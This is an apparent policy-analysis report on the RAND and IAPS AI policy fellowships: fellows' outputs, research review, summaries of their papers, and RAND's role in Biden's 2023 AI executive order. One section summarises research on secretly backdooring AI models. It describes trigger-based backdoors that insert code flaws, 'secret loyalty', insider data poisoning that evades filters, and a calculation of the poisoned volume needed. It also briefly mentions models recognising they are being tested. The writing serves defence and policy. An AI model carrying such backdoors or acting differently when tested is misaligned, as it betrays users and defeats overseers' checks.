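Research reports take the most work. The author has to define a problem, review the evidence, address objections and defend recommendations, often over dozens of pages. Few officials will read all of that, so the summary has to stand on its own. Specialists need the full report to check the argument.

Memos are hard to write despite being short, because the author has to know what the reader can decide and leave out most of what the research turned up. A page or two has little room for evidence, so the reader has to take more on trust. This makes memos especially hard for a newcomer whom nobody in government knows yet.

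A comment on a draft rule or plan has a guaranteed recipient, because an agency has asked for it. The author has to answer the agency's questions by its deadline. In March 2025, for instance, RAND published *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, a comment on the planned AI Action Plan. In it, Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025) picked out the steps they thought most urgent for expanding energy capacity.

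Comments can also suddenly become obsolete. IAPS's *Our Research* includes a response to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting requirements for AI developers, arguing for a larger role for outside evaluators and civil society groups. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those requirements in January 2025. Neither RAND nor IAPS identifies a fellow as an author of these two comments, but fellows do similar work. For example, Steven Veld, a 2025 IAPS fellow, drafted revisions to a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

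Veld also prepared a briefing for congressional staff on evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A briefer has to explain a technical idea to people who may be new to it and answer their questions on the spot. Unlike a report, a briefing lets staff ask about whatever confuses them, but outsiders can rarely find out what anyone said or whether it had any effect.

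Op-eds and magazine articles reach more people but give much less detail. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), published outside RAND's own series, argues that national security leaders should prepare now for AI events that could force them to act this decade. Readers with no background can follow the argument but can't check much of it.

A workshop's value depends on who attends. According to IAPS, Yvette Bourcicot, one of the 2026 fellows, brought senior people together to develop tools and policy for AI verification. The organiser needs a question that busy people will give up an afternoon to discuss, and the useful result may be that participants meet each other or privately change their minds.

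### From a question to a published report

Fellows can need to narrow a question a lot. Dave Banerjee began a report on AI integrity as a 2025 fellow. RAND had already published a framework for preventing the theft of AI models, so Banerjee and his co-author, Onni Aarne, studied the related problem of secret tampering with them. They covered only the most advanced models, focused on poisoned training data, and left out attacks meant to slow a company's AI development by damaging its infrastructure.

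They then built their case from published experiments, company statements and government documents, without running experiments of their own. Short projects probably usually work this way. Banerjee now mentors trainees himself, and in MATS's *Dave Banerjee* he proposes a project with similar steps: surveying existing proposals, turning them into concrete recommendations and writing a public report.

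Writing for officials mostly means matching each recommendation with an agency that could carry it out. It also helps to propose changes to existing government plans. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI security. Banerjee and Aarne recommended including the companies that develop the most advanced models, which is easier than asking for a new institution.

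The work took longer than the standard three-month term. The 2025 fellowship began in September, and the report cites a paper from 3 February 2026, at least six weeks after that term would have ended. Banerjee may have had an extension or finished the report after IAPS hired him.

### Who checks the work

RAND has the more formal system. It introduced its quality standards in 1997 and last revised them in 2022, according to its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*. The six standards are engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. They require a team to consult people with a stake in the problem, weigh competing views fairly, ask a useful question, draw conclusions that follow from its evidence, document its methods and funding, and avoid conflicts of interest.

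RAND applies the standards at the start of a project, during it, and when reviewers assess the product. A fellow who waits until the last month to think about review could therefore find that the study needed a different design. RAND also requires researchers to disclose conflicts of interest and screens projects for them, according to its *Research Integrity*.

RAND's series have different purposes. Its research reports present findings. One of them, *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, studies whether shortages of electrical equipment could hold back American data centers. In the expert insights series, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) sets out 66 barriers to expanding the power supply. RAND published its energy comment on the AI Action Plan as a working paper, a label normally used for less finished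 work. It also catalogues articles that its researchers publish elsewhere. The series is worth checking as well as the RAND name, because RAND's general standards don't specify how many reviewers each kind of product gets.

IAPS does not appear to publish a review procedure. Its *Governance* covers its funding and its accountability to Rethink Priorities, but not how it checks research. Fellows get comments from their supervisors and at weekly work-in-progress sessions. According to On Think Tanks, established American think tanks usually have a mandatory, written review procedure, with rules on which products need review and who assigns the reviewers.

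IAPS fellows get outside feedback. Banerjee and Aarne thank nine people for comments. Tao Burga, a 2024 fellow, wrote a paper about AI chips with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He and his co-authors thank 13 people outside the CNAS production team. Four of them were in Burga's IAPS cohort, and four others had helped write the earlier CNAS and RAND studies that the paper builds on.

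Such reviewers know the subject and are good at catching errors. They are less likely to ask whether the whole approach is a mistake, because several had already spent months developing it. Readers also can't tell from the acknowledgements which objections the authors accepted, so they have to judge the argument largely for themselves.

### The twelve fellows of 2024

The table classifies each fellow's main work. The publications column includes only documents that IAPS has named, in its original account of the cohort or in later material.

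| Fellow | Project | Type | Subject | Named publication | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Chung | Secure federal purchasing of AI; detecting treaty breaches | Research | US procurement, treaties | None | RAND fellowship and doctorate |
| Christopher Covino | Advice on a federal AI safety board, draft technical guidance and a bill | Policy recommendations | US security policy | Article on industry self-regulation | Stayed at the US cybersecurity agency; part-time IAPS adviser |
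| Sumaya Nur Adan | International network of AI safety institutes | Research | International governance | Commentary with IAPS | Research affiliate at Oxford |
| Romeo Dean | How far major powers can monitor each other's AI progress | Research | International treaties | None | AI Futures Project, after his degree |
| Rida Fayyaz | Classification of safeguards for AI agents | Research | AI agents | None | Microsoft |
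| Vinay Hiremath | Framework for auditing how people use AI | Research | Auditing, privacy | None | GovAI |
| Amin Oueslati | Advice on risk rules in the EU's AI code | Policy recommendations | EU regulation | None | The Future Society |
| Ulysse Richard | Steps countries could take to make AI development more predictable | Research | International security | None | Stayed at the UN disarmament office |
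| Jonathan Schmidt | Analysis of drafts of the EU's AI code | Analysis of draft rules | EU regulation | None | The Future Society |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Consultation before the Paris AI summit | Public consultation | International governance | None | The Future Society |
| Jamie Bernardi | Early access to new AI models for defence agencies | Research | Cyber defence | None | Looking for a UK policy role |
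| Tao Burga | Governance mechanisms on AI chips; comparison of AI with nuclear technology | Research | AI chips | Working paper with CNAS | Institute for Progress and New York University |

Eight of the twelve fellows mainly did research. The other four worked on processes that others had started, such as drafting the EU code. Half the cohort dealt mainly with international or European governance.

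The three fellows at The Future Society were the only ones who took jobs at the organisation that hosted their project. None of the other nine immediately took a full-time job at IAPS, though Covino became a part-time adviser and Adan continued on a joint project. The placements seem to have served as long job trials for The Future Society, which was busy with the EU code and the Paris summit. But it may also have been planning to hire before the fellows arrived, and three people are too few to show a pattern.

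IAPS published its account within months of the program's end in October 2024, when many of the fellows' next jobs were still only planned. IAPS had an obvious interest in presenting the fellows well, and the account mentions no failed projects. It lists Covino's recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security's AI board and for technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but IAPS does not say whether either body received or used them.

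The count of three publications is a minimum, because reports often come out long after the research and a fellow's work can appear in a document credited to others. The list also leaves out fellows' later work. According to IAPS, Adan has since co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access, and Covino wrote up IAPS researchers' reactions to the AI Action Plan in 2025. An updated list with a link to every publication would be much more informative.

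### Banerjee's report on tampering with AI

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) ask how an adversary could secretly alter an advanced AI model and what the US government should do about it. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker.

Subversion can be a general political bias, which testers can find fairly easily by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might insert security flaws only when it recognises that it is working on US government software. The paper's greatest long-term concern is secret loyalty, where a model looks for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger. The paper judged that the models of early 2026 were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

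An attacker can plant malicious text on public websites and hope that an AI company collects it for training. This is easy, but the attacker can't control what the company keeps. An insider can study the company's filters first, then poison the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training.

A calculation in one of the report's footnotes shows why filtering is so difficult. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. At an average of 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, those documents total about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of the malicious tokens, one in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million.

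That is only 250,000 documents. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 100 trillion tokens, and the poison would make up about 0.0003 percent of them.

The estimate assumes that 250 surviving documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one tested. It also treats the filter's success rate as fixed, though the filter may catch nearly all the poisoned documents if they resemble each other, or miss most of them if the attacker understands how it works. Another stated assumption is that the filter never removes clean text by mistake. If it wrongly removed 1 percent, the company would lose a trillion tokens of good data.

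Since no single defence is reliable, Banerjee and Aarne recommend using several at once: securing the company's systems, checking training data, inspecting the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They want the government to test these defences by having intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to corrupt test copies of models. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for large federal contractors.

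Their precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. They also propose voluntary NIST security standards, the information-sharing center, and three new government research programs.

The report is more convincing as a description of the problem than as a forecast. It rates governments as the most likely attackers and insiders as "moderately likely", but these ratings rest on judgements of motives and abilities rather than a count of incidents or a formal survey of experts. It acknowledges some uncertainties, including how to test attacks on the earliest stage of training and whether attacks on test copies would be realistic enough.

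The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adopts the report's three types of subversion to explain the risk to federal agencies. No agency appears to have publicly credited the report with influencing a decision. The report probably helped the career of Banerjee, its first author, who now works at IAPS.

### Burga's paper on governing AI chips

Burga wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) with Tim Fist and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. They ask whether security features built into AI chips could make export controls easier to enforce and less burdensome for honest buyers. The paper mainly summarises an earlier, longer CNAS study and adds recommendations for US policymakers.

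In one reported case, a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors before sending the chips to China. Smuggling also hurts honest buyers, because a government that can't tell them from smugglers restricts whole categories of sales, including many harmless sales.

Besides location checks, the paper discusses two ways to limit what a chip can do. The first is to let a chip communicate at high speed with only a fixed number of others. It would still be useful for smaller jobs, but not for training the most advanced models, which takes large numbers of chips that exchange data very quickly. The second is to require a license that the chip uses up as it computes, so a smuggled chip would slow down or stop once its license ran out.

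The paper's most practical recommendation is that the Commerce Department normally approve export licenses for chips with secure location checks to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and normally refuse them for chips without such checks. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop the technology. The paper also recommends that the government fund research on secure chips and develop common standards for them.

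The main weakness is physical security. The paper acknowledges that current chips can't resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in a laboratory, and a government that smuggles chips could be such an attacker. It therefore suggests starting with simple measures such as location checks while researchers work on stronger protection. Buyers also have reason to be suspicious if they remember the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data, and the paper takes that precedent seriously.

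Washington was interested in the idea before this paper appeared. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for proposals for technical limits on chips, and in July 2024 a Senate committee asked the department to report on whether they were feasible. Burga's own contribution is hard to isolate because he was one of three authors and Fist had co-written the earlier study.

CNAS discloses that some of the funding for a paper it published by an IAPS fellow came from DALHAP Investments through RAND. DALHAP is also among the donors that Kalra (2025), a senior information scientist at RAND, lists for RAND's AI center. These ties make it hard to treat the think tanks as independent when they agree.

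### A RAND fellow's work on verifying AI agreements

RAND fellows' reports are harder to identify without a public list of names, but Gabriel Kulp's work is an exception. His MATS profile, online in December 2025, lists him as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND and mentions his work on verifying AI agreements. He was probably a fellow in July 2025, when he and four co-authors published a long study of that subject.

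*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check that others are following rules on large-scale AI. For example, countries might agree to test a powerful model's risks to international security before releasing it widely. The paper draws on existing research, interviews with experts and original analysis.

They found that countries could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. Some would rely on security features inside AI chips, some on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Having several layers helps because a violator would have to evade all of them. If three layers each missed one violation in five, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in 125 would escape all three.

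The hardest question is whether the failures would be unrelated. A government that controls a data center might tamper with the chips, disable the monitors and intimidate the staff at the same time. Much of the technology also still has to be built and tested against determined attackers, so the study's main recommendation is more research and development. Negotiators could not yet rely on its plan for making verification possible.

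Other researchers have also used Kulp's work on chips. Burga and his co-authors use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" throughout their paper and credit a January 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues with introducing it. It is unclear whether Kulp was already a fellow then.

### What fits into three months

A short project can bring scattered research together, compare options and reach officials while they are still deciding. The network of AI safety institutes, which Adan studied, was due to meet in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, too soon for a two-year study to inform the meeting. IAPS published a piece on what the network should do and how to organise it.

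Three months is rarely enough to find out whether a proposal works. Testing Banerjee and Aarne's estimate would require poisoning much larger models, and testing a supposedly secure chip would take months of trying to break it. In late 2025, Kulp was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment, work that suits RAND's longer fellowships better. But the technology or the government may change before a long project's results are ready.

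The best short projects seem to depend on slower work by other people. Burga could write for policymakers because CNAS had already done the technical study, and Banerjee and Aarne could estimate how much poisoned data an attacker needs because Anthropic had run the experiments. A new fellow would do well to look for a question that others have already researched but where nobody has yet explained what the government should do.

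## RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

RAND researchers contributed to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and RAND does not deny this. The dispute is over how much of the text they wrote and whether they were helping the government with its own plans or promoting a donor's. Public accounts name only senior staff, and none shows a research fellow taking part.

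### What Section 4 required

The order also covered subjects such as visas for AI specialists, but the argument about RAND mostly concerns Section 4, on safety and security. That section's main measure was a reporting requirement for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", very capable AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies, according to its text in the Federal Register (2023). Companies would have to tell the government about any training they were doing or planning, who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They would also have to share results from red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. NIST was to write guidance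 on these tests. Until it did, companies would have to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, found exploitable software flaws or could copy itself.

Anyone who had or acquired a large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can work on the same training run, had to report its location and total computing power. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

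The order set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Department could later change:

| What companies had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

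An operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold for models. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of the maximum, the same run would take 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month.

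The threshold for biological models was 1,000 times lower than the general one, and the same cluster could pass it in under 17 minutes at full speed. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a specialised biology model can probably become dangerous with much less computing power than a general one.

None of this was a licensing system. A company that had filed its reports could train and release its model without the government's approval.

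Section 4 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply pieces of a dangerous virus, so the section directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening their orders and customers. The rest of the section covered subjects such as critical infrastructure, labels for AI-generated content, and models whose weights anyone can download.

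### From the April proposal to Cruz's letter

RAND was advising Congress on AI well before the order. Matheny (2023) told the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023 that AI was advancing faster than government policy and that the companies behind it often fell outside the country's national security frameworks (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

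Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal was circulating by 19 April. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott wanted Congress to require licenses that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Before joining RAND, he had worked on technology and national security at the White House science office and the National Security Council.

On 19 September Alstott testified to a subcommittee of the committee that had heard from Matheny in March. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he warned that without safeguards AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions, and he made six recommendations. Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Biden signed the order 41 days after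 the hearing.

In mid-December, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on RAND's part in the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz summarized the report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. According to that summary, Alstott and other RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

Bordelon also had a recording of a meeting at which RAND's own employees raised concerns about its AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger's (2023) interview with Bordelon.

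Some later coverage overstated RAND's role. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND's consulting as including "drafting the final documents". Neither Cruz's letter nor Bordelon's interview supports that claim, since sending the White House drafts, even substantial ones, is different from writing the final text.

The order gave NIST much of the work on testing AI models. In December 2023, the House Science Committee wrote to NIST with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might influence the agency, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023).

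In a letter on 13 September 2024, Cruz wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order and that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony.

The letter is useful for understanding Politico's reporting, but it misdescribes the order. Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor all companies developing an AI model, but its reporting thresholds excluded almost every company. He also wrote that it would determine what content Americans could see. The closest provision in Section 4 is a plan for standards on labelling AI-generated material and on preventing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

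### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Cruz's claim about the six recommendations is easy to check because both texts are public. In the table, a close match means the order contains most of the recommended measure. A partial match has the same aim but lacks an important element, and a generic match shares only an idea common at the time.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
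|---|---|---|
| 1. Require large clusters to be reported and secured, with identity checks on customers doing very large computations | Reports on large clusters, and proposed rules on identifying and reporting foreign cloud customers | Close |
| 2. Require developers of models above a threshold such as 10^26 operations to protect them from theft and leaks | Developers report what protection they have, with the same threshold | Partial |
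| 3. Require independent safety assessments, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results | Generic |
| 4. Create a safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | Nothing comparable | None |
| 5. Require sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it to check their customers | A framework that encourages customer screening | Partial |
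| 6. Require screening of synthetic DNA above a length such as 50 base pairs | A framework that encourages screening, backed by conditions on federal research money | Partial |

The first match is the closest, though the order did not require cluster owners to secure their machines, and its customer checks applied only to foreigners. The two texts also define a large cluster differently. Alstott gave the example of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so 10,000 of them reach about 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold. The chips run faster with less precise arithmetic, but 10,000 of them would still fall short of the threshold.

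The order strikingly uses the same figure of 10^26 as Alstott's second recommendation, but attaches different duties to it. A company with poor security would have broken Alstott's rule. The order only required the company to describe its security, although having to admit a weakness to the government might have pushed it to fix the problem.

Alstott's third recommendation was the most ambitious. He compared the assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches and wanted them before and during training, and again before release. This was close to licensing, since the government could have stopped a model's launch. The order gave the government no such power, but it told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models and the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that might help people make weapons. This may have made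 stronger rules easier to introduce later.

A safe harbor would let companies share problems with their AI systems without fear of punishment. Section 4 offered companies no such protection, though it set up an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure whose subjects included incident response. Requiring companies to report to the Commerce Department might even make a nervous company less willing to volunteer information.

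The last two matches are closer than the words "require" and "encourage" might suggest, because federal agencies that fund life sciences research were to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could ignore the framework, but it would lose those customers. The order mentions manufacturers as well as providers, so the condition may also have covered the machines. The order does not include Alstott's example of 50 base pairs.

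Section 4 of the order, the part Cruz stressed, does not capture "all six" recommendations. The order addresses the subjects of five of them but adopted one at most.

Much of Section 4 also has no counterpart in the testimony, including the parts on AI-generated content and on protecting critical infrastructure. Alstott warned that once a developer publishes a whole model online, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", whereas the order cited "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks from models with freely downloadable weights. It told the Commerce Department to consult the public on these models and report to the president within 270 days.

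### Why a match does not prove authorship

White House staff are unlikely to have simply copied the testimony, because much of the order was probably already written by 19 September. An order that gives detailed instructions and deadlines to so many agencies takes a long time to negotiate. Alstott may even have been recommending measures that he knew the White House was considering, in which case the order partly influenced the testimony.

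RAND could still have shaped the order earlier, through the drafts that Politico described or through conversations. The testimony would then be a public version of advice that officials already had. Comparing the testimony with the order can't show whether this happened. Testing it would require comparing RAND's private drafts with the White House's versions from before and after it received them, and none of these appears to be public.

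Officials and RAND also drew on the same ideas, and people who have worked together and read the same papers can easily propose the same rule. The other two witnesses at Alstott's 19 September hearing were Gregory Allen, who directed a center on AI and advanced technologies, and Dewey Murdick of CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023). Some White House officials had come from the same circle, including Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner.

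Alstott's testimony and the order both use the number 10^26, but this is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it seems. Alstott described the number as several times larger than any AI system made before, so anyone who wanted a round threshold just above existing models would have chosen the same power of ten. A match on a less round number, such as 3.7 × 10^25, would be much harder to explain as coincidence. The two texts don't share their more distinctive figures. Only the order has a separate threshold for biological models, and only the testimony mentions 10,000 chips.

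Resemblance alone is no reason to think that Alstott wrote an order. In June 2026 President Trump signed one that set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. In one way this is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than Biden's order was, because officials can examine a model before the public gets it. But Fortune (2026) linked the administration's renewed interest in testing to the uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model and to worries about cyberwarfare.

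The differences between the testimony and Biden's order don't rule out RAND's involvement in the drafting either. Alstott was addressing senators, who can create new legal duties, whereas a president mostly has to use powers that Congress has already granted. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information from companies, but using it to create an AI licensing agency would have been much harder. A RAND researcher drafting text for the White House would have known this and might have turned a security requirement into a reporting requirement. One would therefore expect partial matches whether or not RAND helped with the drafting.

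Politico's account of the drafts is therefore much better evidence of RAND's role than Cruz's comparison, even though the drafts themselves are not public.

### What RAND has said

RAND's spokespeople first publicly explained its role in December 2023. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Jeffrey Hiday, the spokesperson who had earlier answered Politico's questions about donors, said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, DailyAI reported.

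In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers" (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*).

The claim that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order is compatible with Cruz's statement that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before the signing, that RAND helped the White House draft it. A chief executive can know and talk about his staff's work without doing it. Matheny could also have influenced the debate around the order without helping to craft it. He had hired or led the people who advised the White House, testified on AI and publicly recommended licensing.

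RAND's two explanations are harder to reconcile. RAND said it made an initial recommendation, which means it proposed something first, but it also said it was responding to a request, which suggests that officials started the process. Both could be true if, for example, a White House official asked what the government should require of AI developers and RAND suggested reports on their security.

### Technical assistance or an influence operation

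An AI researcher quoted by Politico considered it crucial that RAND had been the first to recommend key provisions, and thought it should have been helping the administration with its own priorities instead. According to Liberty Nation, whose article was sympathetic to the critics, this turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation".

Think tanks often recommend policies that officials have not thought of, and Congress invites them to hearings partly for that purpose. RAND's ties to the government are also unusually close and long-standing, so it would have been strange if officials writing an order on AI security had not consulted it. They were free to reject its suggestions, and the order's lack of a licensing system suggests that RAND's researchers did not get everything they wanted.

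In Schreckinger's interview, Bordelon said it was not necessarily uncommon for people like Matheny and Alstott to move from the White House to a think tank that still works with it. He was more concerned about their links to effective altruism, a movement associated with the leading AI companies, and about the amount of money behind it.

A donor that pays for work on catastrophic risks doesn't need to ask for any particular provision, because the people doing that work will be ready to draft text when the White House needs it. Bordelon also said that policy experts who doubted the focus on catastrophe were reluctant to criticise such a large funder on the record.

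This is a reasonable concern about who gets to influence policy, but it differs from the charge that RAND acted on a funder's behalf. Liberty Nation supports that charge by pointing to the similarity between the reporting requirement and Open Philanthropy's priorities, which is the same kind of evidence as Cruz's comparison and has the same weakness. Bordelon added that even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger.

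The best criticism of RAND's role is that it wasn't open enough. Readers of the order can't tell which provisions began at RAND, whereas Alstott's testimony gives the author's name and employer and states that the opinions are Alstott's own and that testimony is not a RAND research publication. RAND also doesn't appear to have disclosed whether its reviewers checked the drafts it sent to the White House, although review is one of the main reasons to trust its work. It could have published the drafts after Biden signed the order, when publication could no longer affect the negotiations.

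On the available evidence, RAND's staff probably influenced the parts of Section 4 about advanced models, computing clusters and perhaps DNA screening. The evidence does not show that they controlled the section or that a donor directed them.

### Whether any fellow took part

The only person publicly identified as a contributor to the drafts is Alstott, a senior information scientist who also directed the center that ran the fellowship. Cruz refers to the others only as RAND personnel, which could mean fellows or any other RAND researchers.

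Liberty Nation mentions two fellows at RAND who were funded through Horizon. They were on placement fellowships, not in RAND's own program. The article does not connect them to the executive order, but readers could easily think it does, because it mentions both in a story about Open Philanthropy's network.

No IAPS fellows could have worked on the order in that role, because the first ones started in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed it. Michael Aird, one of the few publicly known RAND fellows, couldn't have worked on it as a RAND fellow either, because he was still co-directing IAPS at the signing. Other RAND fellows are harder to rule out, because the gift that helped start their program came in April 2023 and some may have arrived within months.

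A junior fellow could have contributed usefully without attending a White House meeting, for instance by estimating how much computing power existing models had used or by checking how gene synthesis companies screen their customers. Senior researchers often delegate such work. But nobody seems to have reported that a fellow did this, and a biography that mentions AI policy at RAND in 2023 would not be enough evidence.

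In his letter, Cruz asked for the names of all RAND "employees, fellows, researchers, contractors, and consultants" who had worked on the order or advised anyone in the federal government about it before its publication. A complete answer would show who at RAND was involved.

### What became of the order, the reporting rule and Cruz's request

The Commerce Department did not propose a permanent version of the reporting requirement until 11 September 2024, two days before Cruz wrote to RAND. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, after which the bureau would have sent them further questions.

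The department was willing to change the original numbers, whoever suggested them. Its proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but it raised the connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. This would have excluded clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to training one very large model.

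The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, within days of returning to office. *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025) discusses the revocation as part of a turn towards "relentless innovation".

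A second Trump order required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant exemptions in the meantime, according to notes to the US Code on CounselStack. The law firm Steptoe explained that the proposed rule rested mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. The Act is still law, so a later administration could use it to propose a similar rule. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the 2024 proposal or announced its withdrawal, but in practice it seems to have abandoned the rule.

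Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to answer. Besides the names, he wanted a detailed explanation of RAND's role, a list of meetings from June to November 2023, and documents, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). His party was then in the Senate minority, so he could not subpoena RAND on his own. RAND may have answered privately, but neither side appears to have published a response, and the order's revocation four months later left Cruz with less reason to pursue one.

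## Reported influence through people in government and on policy since 2025

A think tank can affect policy when its former staff take government jobs or when officials take up its published proposals. RAND has advertised that people from its AI center went on to the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, but without naming them. IAPS has made more specific claims, linking its work to parts of President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to two bills on AI chips. Some of IAPS's claims are plausible, but no official appears to have publicly confirmed any of them, and fellows seem to have played a small part at most.

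### How federal agencies borrow staff

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can temporarily take on someone who works for a university or nonprofit by making a written agreement with that employer. The employer usually keeps paying the person, though the agency can reimburse it.

Jason Matheny used the act while he worked in the Biden White House, between March 2021 and June 2022. According to records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan to help craft the administration's AI policies. Buchanan directed the CyberAI project at Georgetown's CSET, Matheny's old organisation.

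This was not a RAND or IAPS fellowship. Matheny did not take over at RAND until July 2022, IAPS had not yet launched, and Buchanan was a professor rather than a trainee. The case shows how a think tank's senior people can reach the White House, but it provides no evidence of what either fellowship achieves.

While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy gave CSET, the center he came from, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, but it doesn't seem to have paid for his White House work.

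Nonprofits such as Horizon can use the act to pay placement fellows while they work in the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In those cases, a donor's money may support someone while they do government work.

### Cruz's objection and Buchanan's reply

Senator Ted Cruz objected to these loans in July 2024, two months before he wrote to RAND. He asked four agencies who was doing the AI work that President Biden had ordered. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that they had also relied on borrowed staff.

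Those numbers are weak evidence because, as Cruz's letter acknowledged, existing employees could have done the work. His point about secrecy is much stronger. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders can't easily find out how many AI officials are on loan or who pays them. Cruz complained that the National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 borrowed staff without disclosing where they came from or what they would work on. With so many, most of these loans are probably ordinary staffing for a science agency and have little to do with AI policy.

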